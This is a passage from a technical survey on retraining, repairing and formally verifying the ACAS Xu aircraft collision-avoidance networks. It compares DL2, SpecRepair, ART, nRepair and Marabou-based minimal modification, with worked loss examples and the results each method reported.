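Each input to an ACAS Xu network is a physical quantity, so a safety property can cover a whole range of encounters. φ3 covers every encounter with an intruder 1500 to 1800 feet ahead and approaching fast, whether or not the training data contains one. Its input region is a fixed box, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the five inputs. The other properties also have one box each, except φ6, which has two.

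φ2's box takes up about 1/5,000 of the input space, and φ3's about 1/40,000,000. Of 10,000 training inputs drawn uniformly at random, about two would fall in φ2's box and almost certainly none in φ3's. The prediction loss therefore has almost no influence on whether φ3 holds, and cubes around the data points would not reach φ3's box either.

A box can also be very wide. φ2 leaves both angles free, so its box covers the full range of two of the five inputs, and a search from a single point can easily miss a violation on the other side of the box. The usual remedy is to start from many points. Flinkow and colleagues used 80 random restarts for the drone.

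Each limit also has to be correctly marked as upper or lower. When the 2025 paper turns φ2 into a box, it lists the intruder's speed of 60 feet per second as a lower limit, although the property sets it as an upper limit. Code that copied this line would train the network on faster intruders and leave out the slow ones that φ2 covers.

### Three translations of "and" and "or"

Every ACAS Xu property except φ1 consists of comparisons between two scores, joined by "and" and "or". φ9 requires SL to have the lowest score, which means SL ≤ COC *and* SL ≤ WL *and* SL ≤ WR *and* SL ≤ SR. φ2 requires COC < WL *or* COC < WR *or* COC < SL *or* COC < SR. φ3 and φ4 also join their comparisons with "or".

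A differentiable logic assigns a number to each comparison and has a rule for combining the numbers. Three versions are relevant to the ACAS Xu experiments. Fischer and colleagues introduced the DL2 system in 2019. SpecRepair is a repair tool by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues. ART is a training method that Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested on ACAS Xu. It measures the distance from the network's scores to the nearest scores that the property allows.

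| Method | Comparison a ≤ b | "and" | "or" | Satisfied when the result is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | max(a − b, 0) | sum | product | 0 |
| SpecRepair | b − a | minimum | maximum | 0 or more |
| ART | max(a − b, 0) / √2 | maximum | minimum | 0 |

DL2 turns each comparison into a loss equal to the amount by which the comparison fails. It translates "and" into a sum, which is zero only if every term is zero, and "or" into a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. For a strict comparison such as COC < WL, DL2 adds a fixed penalty when the two scores are equal. This penalty has zero gradient, so it doesn't help gradient descent.

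SpecRepair first calculates a satisfaction function, which is positive when the scores comply with room to spare and negative when they violate the property. For φ2 it is

$$f_{\text{sat}} = \max(y_{WL}, y_{WR}, y_{SL}, y_{SR}) - y_{COC}$$

The training penalty is then $\max(0, -f_{\text{sat}})$, which ignores the positive values.

The √2 in ART's row converts a difference between two scores into a distance. If COC scores 0.2 more than SL, the smallest change that makes them equal is to lower COC by 0.1 and raise SL by 0.1. The length of that change is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.141$, or 0.2 divided by √2. For a complicated property, the maximum-and-minimum rule may not give the true shortest distance, as Lin and colleagues point out, but a result of zero still means that the scores satisfy the property.

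SpecRepair's penalty and ART's distance are almost the same loss. Negating the satisfaction function swaps its minimums and maximums, so for any property that only compares pairs of scores, the two losses differ by a constant factor of √2. For φ1, which compares one score with a fixed limit, they are identical. The methods differ much more in where they evaluate the loss.

Fuzzy logics, an older family of translations, require every statement to have a truth value between 0 and 1, so using them would mean first mapping the unbounded ACAS Xu scores into that range.

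The table of logics in the 2025 framework paper swaps DL2's two rules, giving the product for "and" and the sum for "or". The original DL2 paper, the 2026 paper and *Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024) all use the sum for "and" and the product for "or". The error is probably only a misprint, but in code, using the sum for "or" would make the φ2 loss reach zero only when COC scored below all four turns. That would train the network to advise "clear of conflict" throughout the box, a much stronger requirement than φ2.

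### φ2 on one set of scores

Suppose a network gives these scores at some input in φ2's box: COC 1.2, WL 0.9, WR 0.7, SL 1.0 and SR 0.4. COC has the highest score, so the network violates φ2. COC's score exceeds the other four by 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8.

DL2 multiplies the gaps to get 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.024. SpecRepair's penalty is the smallest gap, 0.2, because the scores would satisfy the property as soon as SL's score matched COC's. ART's distance is 0.2/√2, or about 0.141.

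Suppose training halves all four gaps, to 0.15, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.4. The table shows each loss before and after, and its slope, which is how fast the loss falls as the COC score decreases.

| Loss | Value | Value with gaps halved | Slope | Slope with gaps halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0.024 | 0.0015 | 0.278 | 0.035 |
| SpecRepair penalty | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| ART distance | 0.141 | 0.071 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

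For φ2, the DL2 loss is a product of four gaps, so halving every gap divides the loss by 16 and its slope by 8. The other two losses halve, and their slopes stay the same until the violation disappears. Multiplying every score by ten would multiply the DL2 loss by 10,000 but the other two by only ten, so a value of $\lambda$ that works with DL2 in one set of units could be useless in another.

The fading slope comes from the product, so it does not affect "and", which DL2 translates as a sum. If the network produced the same five scores for an input in the box of φ9, SL would exceed WL by 0.1, WR by 0.3 and SR by 0.6. The DL2 loss would be 1.0, the sum of these gaps, and each of the three failed comparisons would keep its full slope until it was satisfied. SpecRepair's penalty would be 0.6 and ART's distance about 0.424, and both would act only on SL and SR, the pair with the largest gap.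 WL and WR would get no correction until the SR gap had shrunk to the size of theirs.

No translation avoids every such drawback. Flinkow and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no rule for combining two numbers can meet all three of these conditions: it always responds to both numbers, it returns the same number when both are equal, and it gives the same result however three or more numbers are grouped. Minimum and maximum fail the first condition, while sums and products fail the second.

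These calculations use invented scores and do not explain why any method did better or worse on ACAS Xu. A small slope need not stop training, because $\lambda$ can make up for it. The 2026 scheme, which rescales the property term at every step, would cancel most of the fading. That paper's experiments on image classifiers could not separate the effect of the rules for "and" and "or" from the effect of each logic's range of values.

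Lowering COC to 1.09 and raising SL to 1.11 would bring all three losses to zero, but SR would still have the lowest score, so the aircraft would receive a needless advisory to turn strong right.

### Samples, counterexamples and bounds

The joint objective requires the worst violation in the whole box. If a program calculated that maximum exactly, a property loss of zero would prove the property. An exact calculation takes a lot of computation, so training methods replace the maximum with something easier to compute.

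**Sampled points.** The simplest substitute is to draw random inputs from the box and average their losses. This misses small pockets of violations. In five dimensions, a pocket one tenth as wide as the box in each direction fills one part in 100,000 of the box's volume. Five thousand random points would all miss it 95% of the time.

**Counterexamples found by search.** A search can follow the slope of the loss towards worse inputs. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point in the box and calculates how the loss changes with each input. It then takes a step towards a larger violation and moves any input that has left the box back to the nearest limit, which is trivial for a box. Fischer and colleagues recommend moving inputs back over adding a penalty for leaving the region, because two penalties of different sizes can keep the search from making progress on one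 of its goals.

A search of this kind finds violations that sampling misses. Flinkow and colleagues trained one version of the drone controller to limit how sharply its output could change. That version passed on every random sample, but the search found violations in 28% of cases.

The search can also fail because the DL2 loss is zero wherever a network satisfies φ2, which leaves no gradient to follow towards a nearby violation. The original DL2 method avoids this by minimizing the loss of the *opposite* property, "COC has the highest score", which is positive wherever φ2 holds and falls as COC's score rises relative to the others. However, this loss reaches zero at the first counterexample, so minimizing it doesn't guide the search to a worse one. SpecRepair's satisfaction function avoids both problems because it falls towards zero as the search approaches a violation and becomes more negative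 as the violation gets worse. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues search for the lowest value they can find, and report that this led to more successful repairs than stopping at the first negative one.

Flinkow and colleagues' results on clothing images show how much the choice of search matters. They used DL2 to train networks not to confuse clothes with shoes when every pixel could change slightly. On average, 99.8% of random samples satisfied the property, and a search using the same DL2 loss found no violation for 99.8% of the images. That figure fell to 61.8% when the search used the loss from their own logic, QLL. Marabou, with 30 seconds per query, proved the property for 31.0% of the images it checked and left another 36.6% undecided.

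A verifier such as Marabou or ReluVal can find violations that a gradient search misses, but it is slower and may return a mild violation instead of the worst one. As with any other list of training points, bringing the loss to zero on the verifier's counterexamples shows only that the network now complies at those inputs, and the change in weights may have created a violation elsewhere. Only another run of the verifier can prove the property. Lin and colleagues tried training on 5,000 sampled points and, separately, on counterexamples from ReluVal. Neither approach secured the properties in most cases on the eight ACAS Xu networks they tested.

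DL2 comes with a theorem that its loss is zero if and only if the constraint is satisfied, but this applies only at the inputs where the loss is evaluated. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that the theorem is of little use because the loss is never exactly zero in practice. That seems too strong for ACAS Xu, where the φ2 loss at an input is exactly zero once any turn scores higher than COC. The more serious problem is that zero loss at the evaluated inputs does not show that the constraint holds at the infinitely many other inputs in the box.

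**Guaranteed output bounds.** Instead of testing individual inputs, one can push the whole box through the network, as Marabou does when it tightens its bounds, and get a guaranteed range for each score. The property loss is then the worst loss that any scores within those ranges could have. For φ2 with simple ranges, the worst case puts COC at its upper limit $u_{COC}$ and every turn at its lower limit $l_i$. ART's distance then becomes

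$$L = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\max\!\left(0,\; u_{COC} - \max_{i \ne COC} l_i\right)$$

If COC's score stays between 0.2 and 0.6 across the region and SL's between 0.7 and 1.1, the loss is zero. SL's score is higher than COC's at every input, so φ2 holds throughout the region.

Bounds are the only one of these substitutes for which zero loss amounts to a proof. The reason is that they err in the opposite direction:

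$$\text{largest loss at the tested inputs} \;\le\; \max_{x \in B} L_{\text{prop}}(f_\theta(x)) \;\le\; \text{largest loss within the bounds}$$

The true worst violation lies between the worst violation found on tested inputs and the computed upper bound. If the upper bound is zero, the true worst violation is also zero, barring rounding errors. A zero on the tested inputs doesn't establish this, because an untested input could still violate the property.

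A positive loss confirms a real violation when it is computed at a tested input, but it may be a false alarm when it is computed from bounds. If the range for SL in the example widened to between 0.5 and 1.1, and no other turn's lower limit was higher, the loss would rise to about 0.07 even if no input in the region broke φ2. In Lin and colleagues' example of a two-input network, the bounds for the whole region gave a loss of about 8.4. After they cut the region into smaller pieces, the largest loss in any piece was about 6.5, so no real input could have produced a loss of 8.4.

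φ2 is particularly awkward for simple ranges. The property allows SL to outscore COC in one part of the box and SR to do so in another, but the formula gives zero only if a single turn outscores COC everywhere. A network can therefore satisfy φ2 at every input and still have a positive loss, unless the method divides the box into pieces small enough for one turn to stay ahead of COC in each.

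## Training on output bounds over whole input regions (ART, 2019–2022)

ART, short for Abstraction Refinement-guided Training, produced safe versions of all 45 ACAS Xu networks without calling a verifier. Lin and colleagues released a first version in 2019 and a revised one in 2020. The method passes boxes of inputs through the network, computes the property loss from the resulting output bounds, and splits the boxes where the bounds are too loose. Running a program on sets of values in this way is called abstract interpretation. Singh's 2025 monograph surveys its use in checking trained neural networks and guiding their training.

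### Cutting a box in two

Lin and colleagues show why the cutting matters with a two-input network for an imaginary car radar. Its inputs are an object's relative speed $v$ and angle $\theta$, and its outputs are scores for "Report" and "Ignore". Unlike in ACAS Xu, the higher score determines the decision.

$$q_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(v + 0.5\,\theta), \qquad q_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(v - \theta)$$

$$y_{\text{Report}} = q_1 - q_2, \qquad y_{\text{Ignore}} = 0.5\,q_1 + q_2$$

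The property requires Report to outscore Ignore whenever $v$ is between 0 and 5 and $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 2.5. The untrained network violates it. For example, at $v = 4$ and $\theta = 1$, Report scores 1.5 and Ignore scores 5.25.

Interval arithmetic puts $q_1$ between 0.25 and 6.25, and $q_2$ between 0 and 4.5. Report therefore scores at least 0.25 − 4.5 = −4.25, and Ignore at most 3.125 + 4.5 = 7.625. On these bounds, Ignore could exceed Report by up to 11.875. (Dividing by √2 gives the loss of about 8.4 mentioned earlier.) No real input produces this gap, because the calculation sets $q_1$ to 0.25 for Report and to 6.25 for Ignore. The largest actual gap is 6.375, at $v = 5$ and $\theta = 0.5$.

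Smaller boxes leave less room for such contradictions, but it matters where one cuts:

| Boxes | Largest possible lead for "Ignore", according to the bounds |
|---|---|
| The whole region | 11.875 |
| Two halves, cut on angle | 11.625 |
| Two halves, cut on speed | 9.375 |
| Four quarters, cut on both | 9.125 |

Cutting on speed helps ten times as much as cutting on angle, and cutting on both helps very little more than cutting on speed alone. Halving all five inputs of an ACAS Xu network would turn each box into 32, and halving them again would make 1,024. ART cuts a box along one input at a time. It chooses the input by using the property loss in a heuristic similar to the ReluVal verifier's.

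Lin and colleagues alternated between cutting the input region into boxes and adjusting the network's weights. In the radar example, the loss reached zero after 11 rounds, and by then they had cut the region into 76 boxes.

### The training loop

For an ACAS Xu network, the procedure runs roughly as follows. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

1. Take the input boxes of the properties that apply to the network. Split them into as many as 5,000 smaller boxes before changing any weights.
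2. Bound the five scores over each box. The radar example uses plain intervals, but for ACAS Xu the program uses DeepPoly, the tighter method that Marabou also uses by default.
3. Compute each box's property loss from the worst scores that the bounds allow.
4. Add the prediction loss on the ordinary training inputs, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to lower the total.
5. Split the boxes with the largest property loss, up to 200 of them per epoch.
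6. Repeat until the property loss is zero on every box, or give up after 100 epochs.

Step 4 works because the bounds are formulas in the network's weights, so gradient descent can calculate how a small change to any weight would move the upper limit of COC's score over a whole box. Training can then reduce the loss either by moving the scores further apart or by finding weights that make DeepPoly's bounds tighter. Tighter bounds don't change whether the property holds, but they make the network easier to check. ART therefore favours networks that DeepPoly can prove safe, and it may pass over networks that are equally safe but harder to bound.

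A weight update that lowers the loss on one box can raise it on another where it was already zero. ART recomputes the loss on every box for each new set of weights, and all the boxes must reach zero loss with the same weights.

### Why a loss of zero is a proof

Because the output bounds are guaranteed, a loss of zero on a box means that the property holds at every input in it. Each cut splits a box into two halves with no gap between them, so the boxes together always cover the property's whole region. Zero loss on every box therefore proves the property for that region.

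Marabou proves this kind of statement when it returns UNSAT, so running it on the finished network would prove the statement a second time. That run could catch a bug in ART's code, since ART's proofs depend on its own implementation of the bounds, including their floating-point arithmetic. Marabou can also record a certificate for an independent program to check.

Two details weaken the guarantee slightly. Lin and colleagues define the distance as zero when two scores tie, even if the property requires one to be strictly lower, whereas the Marabou query for φ2 counts a tie for the highest score as a violation. Their 2019 pseudocode also lets the user stop training at a small positive loss, but their theorem covers only zero loss, so there is no proof for the boxes where some loss remains.

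Reaching exactly zero is hard, and CT-BaB, a later method for training controllers, doesn't require it. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) presents the method, which also splits difficult boxes after every epoch but may finish with up to 6% of them unproved. The verifier α,β-CROWN then completes the proof. Because α,β-CROWN would normally start from the whole region and probably split it differently, the researchers modified it to load the boxes already made during training. Nothing in ART rules out leaving some boxes for Marabou to prove in the same way on ACAS Xu.

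### Results on the 45 networks

Lin and colleagues followed the usual count of 36 unsafe networks and nine safe ones. Two of the 36 were Reluplex's false alarms, so 11 of the networks satisfied their properties before training. They could not get the original training data either, so for each network they drew 10,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs uniformly from the input space and labeled each with the original network's advisory. Accuracy here is therefore how often the new network agrees with the original on uniformly drawn inputs. They also trained every network without splitting any boxes.

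| | 36 "unsafe" networks | 9 "safe" networks |
|---|---|---|
| Proved by ART | 36 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Mean accuracy of ART's networks | 96.10% | 96.25% |
| Proved without splitting | 34 (94.44%) | 8 (88.89%) |

With splitting, ART proved the properties on all 45 networks, and training took about a minute per network on average. All the proofs came from DeepPoly bounds computed inside ART.

According to the table in the 2020 paper, 42 of the 45 runs without splitting succeeded. The paper's text describes these runs as failing "for all cases", which probably means that they did not succeed in every case. The three remaining networks were unproved but not necessarily unsafe, and an exact verifier such as Marabou could have determined whether they were safe.

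So splitting made a proof possible for only three networks, but it seems to matter more for accuracy. In the 2019 version, Lin and colleagues trained eight networks with different numbers of boxes and compared each with a network trained on the same data without a property loss. Without splitting, accuracy often dropped substantially and fluctuated between epochs. It improved with up to 100 boxes, and with up to 5,000 it often exceeded the comparison network's accuracy.

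This fits the way the loss works. Over a large box the bounds are loose, so the loss penalizes violations that don't exist, and training distorts the network to remove them. The gains over ordinary training are harder to explain. Lin and colleagues attribute them to a synergy between the two losses, but it seems at least as likely that the ordinary networks were not very good after the 50 epochs of training used in these comparisons.

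### Where the lost accuracy went

A mean accuracy of 96.10% corresponds to about 195 changed advisories among 5,000 test inputs. Hardly any of these changes can be corrections of φ2 violations, because the box for φ2 is so small that a typical test set contains one input from it.

The nine "safe" networks needed no repair, and leaving them unchanged would have kept their accuracy at 100%. After ART they agreed with the originals 96.25% of the time, nearly the same rate as the "unsafe" group. Most of the accuracy loss therefore also seems to come from training a new network on limited data, whether or not the original needed repair.

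*Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023) describes ART as training its networks from scratch, and finds it a little faster but less accurate than the paper's own repair method. Ten thousand inputs are not many for this purpose. An even grid of that size over five dimensions would have only about six values per dimension, whereas the lookup table had 120 million states.

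The 2019 version's prediction loss also discards cost information, which the accuracy figure does not measure. The version uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which rewards a network for choosing the right advisory but not for matching its five scores to the original costs. ACAS Xu needs those costs whenever its sensors leave several states possible.

### Training on individual points instead

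Bounds take more computation than the loss at a single input, so Lin and colleagues also tested whether they were necessary. Most properties stayed unproved in the 2020 runs on sampled points and ReluVal counterexamples, and accuracy often changed sharply.

The 2019 version gives more detail about an earlier attempt to train one network with counterexamples to properties φ1 to φ4. At the start of every epoch, ReluVal spent about ten seconds checking the four properties and returned at most one counterexample for each. Lin and colleagues added these to the earlier counterexamples and trained on all of them together with the 10,000 ordinary inputs.

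A counterexample has no correct label, because a property such as φ3 rules out one advisory but doesn't specify which of the others is right. Lin and colleagues treated every advisory as correct except the one the network had wrongly given. After one epoch the network gave the same advisory for every input, and it had not recovered when they stopped after ten epochs.

They conclude that it is difficult to train safe networks on counterexamples. The 2020 results, which cover eight networks, support this to some extent. The 2019 collapse is much weaker evidence, because four extra inputs among 10,000 should not be enough to ruin a network. If they did, the most likely cause is the way the experiment weighted or labelled them.

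The labelling rule also fits φ2 badly. A network that violates φ2 ranks COC last, so the advisory it gives is a turn. The rule trains it to give any advisory except that turn, which it can do by switching to a different turn and still ranking COC last. A loss built from φ2 itself, such as the ones in DL2 or SpecRepair, requires that COC not be ranked last.

These comparisons leave open how well counterexamples would work with a better loss and a network that already performs well at the start.

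### Reordering the scores instead of retraining

Leino and colleagues raised the more basic objection that training is unnecessary for nine of the ten properties. Their self-correcting networks keep the original weights and add a final layer that reorders the scores whenever they break a property.

For each input, this layer checks which property regions contain it. If the five scores already satisfy every property that applies, they pass through unchanged. Otherwise the layer looks for an order that the properties allow, preferring one that keeps the network's top choice first, and rearranges the scores to match. The output satisfies the properties at every input, whatever the network's weights, so the guarantee still holds after retraining. The proof is about the small program that reorders the scores, so no Marabou search is needed.

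In the φ2 example, the invented scores were COC 1.2, WL 0.9, WR 0.7, SL 1.0 and SR 0.4. COC has the highest score, which φ2 forbids. The layer can swap the scores of COC and SL, giving COC 1.0 and SL 1.2, so the network now satisfies φ2. SR still has the lowest score, so the aircraft receives the same advisory as before, a strong right turn away from a distant and almost stationary intruder.

Leino and colleagues ran ART for comparison with their self-correcting networks, using the same kind of test as Lin and colleagues. The self-correcting networks agreed with the originals on 100% of inputs, and the ART networks on about 94%, slightly below the figure that Lin and colleagues had reported. Lin and colleagues have published their code, with a script for each experiment and the logs of their own runs, so others can look for the cause of the difference.

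The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the layer rarely needs to change the advisory. It does nothing outside the property regions, and inside them it changes the advisory only if the violated property concerns which advisory ranks first. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) counts 36 violations across the 45 networks: 34 of φ2, one of φ7 and one of φ8. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) also has 34 networks that violate φ2, one more than *SpecRepair* lists. On either count, nearly all the corrections reorder advisories that the aircraft was not going to receive, and only N1,9 and N2,9 ever need a different first choice.

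As an objection to ART, this is still a strong one. If the goal is a network that provably satisfies φ2 and otherwise behaves as before, reordering achieves it exactly, while ART changes about one advisory in 25 across the rest of the input space. But the extra layer has costs of its own:

- It has to run every time the network does. Leino and colleagues put the delay at under a millisecond on a graphics card, but the aim of compressing ACAS Xu was to fit it onto old aircraft computers, which have no such hardware.
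- It cannot enforce φ1, because reordering five numbers doesn't make any of them smaller. ART's loss handles φ1 in the same way as the other properties.
- It leaves the network's own behaviour as it was.

The last of these matters most for φ8, the one violation that the networks' developers wanted to fix. φ8 applies when the intruder's direction is between −π and −0.75π. The correction stops at −0.75π, and just beyond that angle N2,9 gives the same advisory as before, even if that advisory is wrong in the same way. The advisory could then change abruptly as the intruder crosses −0.75π. Retraining changes the network on both sides of that angle, so it might also remove the mistake outside the region, although ART's property loss depends only on the network's outputs inside it.

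## Fine-tuning on counterexamples: SpecRepair, DL2 and a Marabou-based repair compared (2020–2022)

ART trained its networks on 10,000 sampled inputs and changed about one advisory in 25. A repair that starts from the original weights should change fewer advisories, because the original network already handles most inputs well. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups tried such repairs on ACAS Xu. Each took inputs at which a network broke a property, altered the network until it handled those inputs correctly, and ran a verifier to look for further violations. One group used Marabou to find the smallest possible change to the weights, another retrained the network with a property loss, and the third replaced the outputs of a few hidden units with constants.

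### Solving for the weights

Marabou normally holds the weights fixed and searches for an input. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) instead searched for new weights, keeping fixed an input that the network had handled badly.

If every weight may change, the problem is very hard, because changes in one layer multiply changes in the next. Goldberger and colleagues therefore allowed changes in only one layer. The earlier layers' outputs for the given input are then fixed, so the chosen layer's weighted sums depend linearly on the weight changes. The later layers are an ordinary ReLU network, so Marabou can treat the weight changes as the inputs of a new network and check whether any changes of size δ or less produce the required output. SAT gives a repair, and UNSAT means this layer has no repair that small. A binary search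 over δ then finds the smallest repair, to within a small tolerance.

The paper's toy network has two hidden units and two outputs. For one input, the hidden units output 0 and 2, and the scores are −2 and 2. Suppose the first score should be at least as high as the second, and only the output layer may change. The first hidden unit outputs zero, so its weights make no difference. The second unit's weights are −1 and 1, and the requirement on their changes $w_3$ and $w_4$ is

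$$2(-1 + w_3) \;\ge\; 2(1 + w_4), \qquad \text{or} \qquad w_3 - w_4 \ge 2$$

If the "smallest" repair is the one that minimizes the largest change to any single weight, it raises one weight by 1 and lowers the other by 1. Both scores are then exactly 0, so they tie.

When the repair changes only the output layer, no ReLU follows the changed weights, so the search is a linear program and doesn't require Marabou. When Goldberger and colleagues measured the repair by the sum of the absolute changes, they needed a verifier that supports absolute values. Correcting several inputs at once requires one copy of the network per input. The earlier the changed layer, the more units each copy contains and the harder the query becomes.

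Fixing a few inputs does not establish a property, so they put the search inside a loop:

1. Start a list with one known counterexample.
2. Find the smallest change to the original network that corrects every input on the list.
3. Run the verifier on the modified network. If it proves the property, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the new counterexample to the list and return to step 2.

If the loop finishes, no smaller change to that layer would satisfy the property, because any change that does must correct every input on the list.

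### Several days on one network

Goldberger and colleagues tried the loop on one ACAS Xu network. A verifier had already found that the network violated a property, which they describe as requiring a weak turn or no turn. The property is almost certainly φ8 and the network N2,9, since the only other violations Reluplex found were of φ2.

Goldberger and colleagues changed only the output layer, which has 250 weights, and minimized the sum of the changes. The first two rounds each changed one weight and the third changed two, all by roughly 0.002 to 0.003. Each of the first two repairs left a violation somewhere else. They stopped the program after several days, while it was still checking the third repaired network, so they did not learn whether that network satisfied the property. The counterexamples were far apart, which they took as a sign that the violation was not minor.

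They chose the smallest change because it should disturb other behaviour least, but their own experiments on a digit-recognition network with 97% accuracy show that this is not guaranteed. They looked for the smallest output-layer change that would make the network give a different answer for one chosen image. When they measured size by the sum of the changes, accuracy averaged 94% afterwards but fell to 56% in the worst case. Those sums were between about 22 and 36. The changes to the ACAS Xu network were thousands of times smaller and probably did far less damage, but the paper gives no agreement figure for that network.

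*Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) builds on this method and removes its restriction to one layer. It cuts the network into sections, chooses new values for the units at each cut, and uses Marabou to solve a one-layer problem in every section. In the paper's toy example, changing two layers instead of one reduces the total change from 2.21 to 2.11. The method also requires the right score to win by a small margin, which rules out ties. The tool corrects a finite list of inputs, so proving a property would still need an outer loop like the one Goldberger and colleagues use.

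Speed is a problem for all verification-based repair. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) puts the limit at a few hundred neurons, about the size of an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 hidden units.

### SpecRepair's growing penalties

SpecRepair finds counterexamples with a search that is much faster than a verifier, then uses a verifier for the final proof. *SpecAttack* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the SpecRepair paper, describes the method in detail.

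The search minimizes the satisfaction function, which is negative wherever the network breaks the property. It uses SHGO, a global optimizer that samples points across the region and joins them into a mesh to approximate the function's shape. SHGO needs no gradients, but it can miss violations. On the original 45 networks, a single pass missed seven violations that SpecRepair found after adding starting points where the relevant advisory had its highest or lowest score.

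SpecRepair then retrains the network on the ordinary data and all the counterexamples together. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{pred}}(\theta) + \sum_i \mu_i \max\bigl(0,\; \epsilon - f_{\text{sat}}(x_i)\bigr)$$

where $x_i$ is a counterexample, $\mu_i$ is its penalty weight, which keeps doubling from 1 until the counterexample is gone, and $\epsilon$ is a margin of 0.0001.

A simplified case shows why the doubling works. Suppose that at some input in φ2's box, the highest-scoring turn is 0.2 below COC. Call the gap $g$, so that $g = -0.2$ and φ2 needs $g$ to be positive. Suppose also that moving the gap costs $8(g + 0.2)^2$ in prediction loss. Training then settles at the minimum of

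$$8(g + 0.2)^2 + \mu \max(0,\; 0.0001 - g)$$

With $\mu = 1$ the gap ends at −0.1375, and with $\mu = 2$ at −0.075. With $\mu = 4$ it reaches 0.0001 and stops, because the penalty is then zero. A squared penalty, $\mu g^2$, would leave the gap at $-1.6/(8+\mu)$, which is negative for every $\mu$. SpecRepair's penalty can therefore correct an input with a finite weight. If a counterexample remains uncorrected, SpecRepair can raise its weight without raising the weight on the others.

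The example also shows the drawback of stopping early, because the repaired score is ahead by only 0.0001, which equals the verification competition's tolerance for near-ties.

After retraining, SpecRepair searches again and retrains on any new counterexamples it finds. It then runs ERAN, a verifier that includes the DeepPoly method, to prove the property over the whole region. In the final version of the paper, the median ACAS Xu instance took about five minutes, with median times of 265 seconds for verification, 13 seconds for retraining and 6.5 seconds for the search. A method that relied on the verifier to find every counterexample would repeat the slowest step each time.

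### nRepair's patched copies

*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* introduced nRepair, which patches copies of the network and leaves the original unchanged. It runs DeepPoly on the property's input region and, if the proof fails, splits the region in two and tries each half. When the splitting ends, nRepair patches one copy of the network for each piece that is still unproved. A gate then sends each input to the copy for its piece, or to the original network if it lies in none of the unproved pieces.

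To patch a copy, nRepair takes one counterexample and calculates which hidden unit has the most influence on the violation. It replaces that unit's output with a constant, shifted in the direction that reduces the violation, and runs DeepPoly again. It may alter up to 15 of the 300 units. For φ2, the quantity it reduces is

$$\frac{e^{y_{COC}}}{\sum_i e^{y_i}}$$

where the sum covers all five scores. Unlike the losses in DL2 and SpecRepair, this one never reaches zero, so it can't show by itself that an input complies.

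The nRepair experiments covered 34 networks for φ2, N1,9 for φ7 and N2,9 for φ8, with a limit of one hour each. The reported success rate of 98.46% is the average share of pieces repaired. nRepair repaired every piece in 32 of the 36 cases. In the other four, it left at least one piece unrepaired on each of N3,9, N4,6 and N4,8 for φ2, and two of the 11 pieces on N1,9 for φ7.

On N2,9 it repaired all 11 pieces, so DeepPoly proved φ8 there. That is a better result for φ8 than Goldberger and colleagues obtained with several days of computing. Success depended on the size of the shifts, and at least one piece stayed unrepaired at each of the five smallest settings tested. Like Leino and colleagues' reordering layer, the repair applies only inside φ8's region.

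The reported 97.51% agreement with the original networks was measured only on inputs inside the property's region where the original already satisfied the property. Outside the region the original network runs unchanged, so agreement there is 100%. The patched system can be about 20 times the size of the original. Even at that size, 45 networks of 13,305 numbers each, stored at four bytes per number, would take up about 48 MB, well under the 120 MB target for older avionics.

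### The 36-instance comparison

The final version of SpecRepair, published in 2022, compares the three methods with DL2. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues used 36 instances, each pairing a network with one or more properties to satisfy. They paired 33 networks with φ2, N1,9 with φ7, N2,9 with φ8, and N2,9 again with φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4 and φ8 together. Each tool had three hours per instance, and ERAN performed the final check. Agreement is again measured between the repaired network and the original on random inputs, and the score error is the average difference between their scores.

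| Tool | Repaired and proved by ERAN | Median agreement with the original | Median score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 of 36 | 99.5% | 0.1 |
| nRepair | 29 of 36 | 87.6% | 1996.1 |
| DL2 | 3 of 36 | 93.4% | 6.03 |
| Minimal modification | 0 of 35 | – | – |

Minimal modification timed out on all 35 instances. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues attribute this to the amount of computation needed to change weights directly with Marabou, which fits Goldberger and colleagues' experience. A longer time limit might have allowed some repairs, but several days had not been enough for one network.

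All 28 of SpecRepair's successes concern φ2, as do DL2's three (N2,2, N2,7 and N4,3). No tool obtained a proof of φ7 on N1,9, φ8 on N2,9 or the five-property combination. SpecRepair timed out on φ8, on the combination and on four of the φ2 networks (N2,5, N2,6, N3,9 and N5,5). ERAN returned "unknown" for φ7 on N1,9 and φ2 on N3,6, so those two networks may be safe.

The comparison therefore shows that SpecRepair is good at repairing φ2, the property whose violations Katz and colleagues had judged acceptable, but it includes no successful repair of a case where the aircraft would have received a forbidden advisory. The nRepair paper reports one, for φ8. The 2021 version of the SpecRepair paper also reported that nRepair, which it called "neuron fixation", repaired both φ7 and φ8, but the φ7 repair left the network useless, since it agreed with the original on only 0.04% of inputs.

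SpecRepair preserved the original network's advisories much better than ART did (99.5% agreement against 96.1%), although the two tests used different inputs. It still changed more advisories than φ2 required. φ2's box holds about 0.02% of the input space, so if the test inputs were spread evenly, nearly all of the 0.5% that changed were outside it.

nRepair's 87.6% is harder to explain. With its gates in place, the original network would handle about 99.98% of evenly spread inputs, and agreement could hardly fall below that. The likeliest explanation is that the comparison ran a patched network over the whole input space, which nRepair's design does not intend. In the 2021 version, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues themselves attribute the poor result to a design aimed at small regions.

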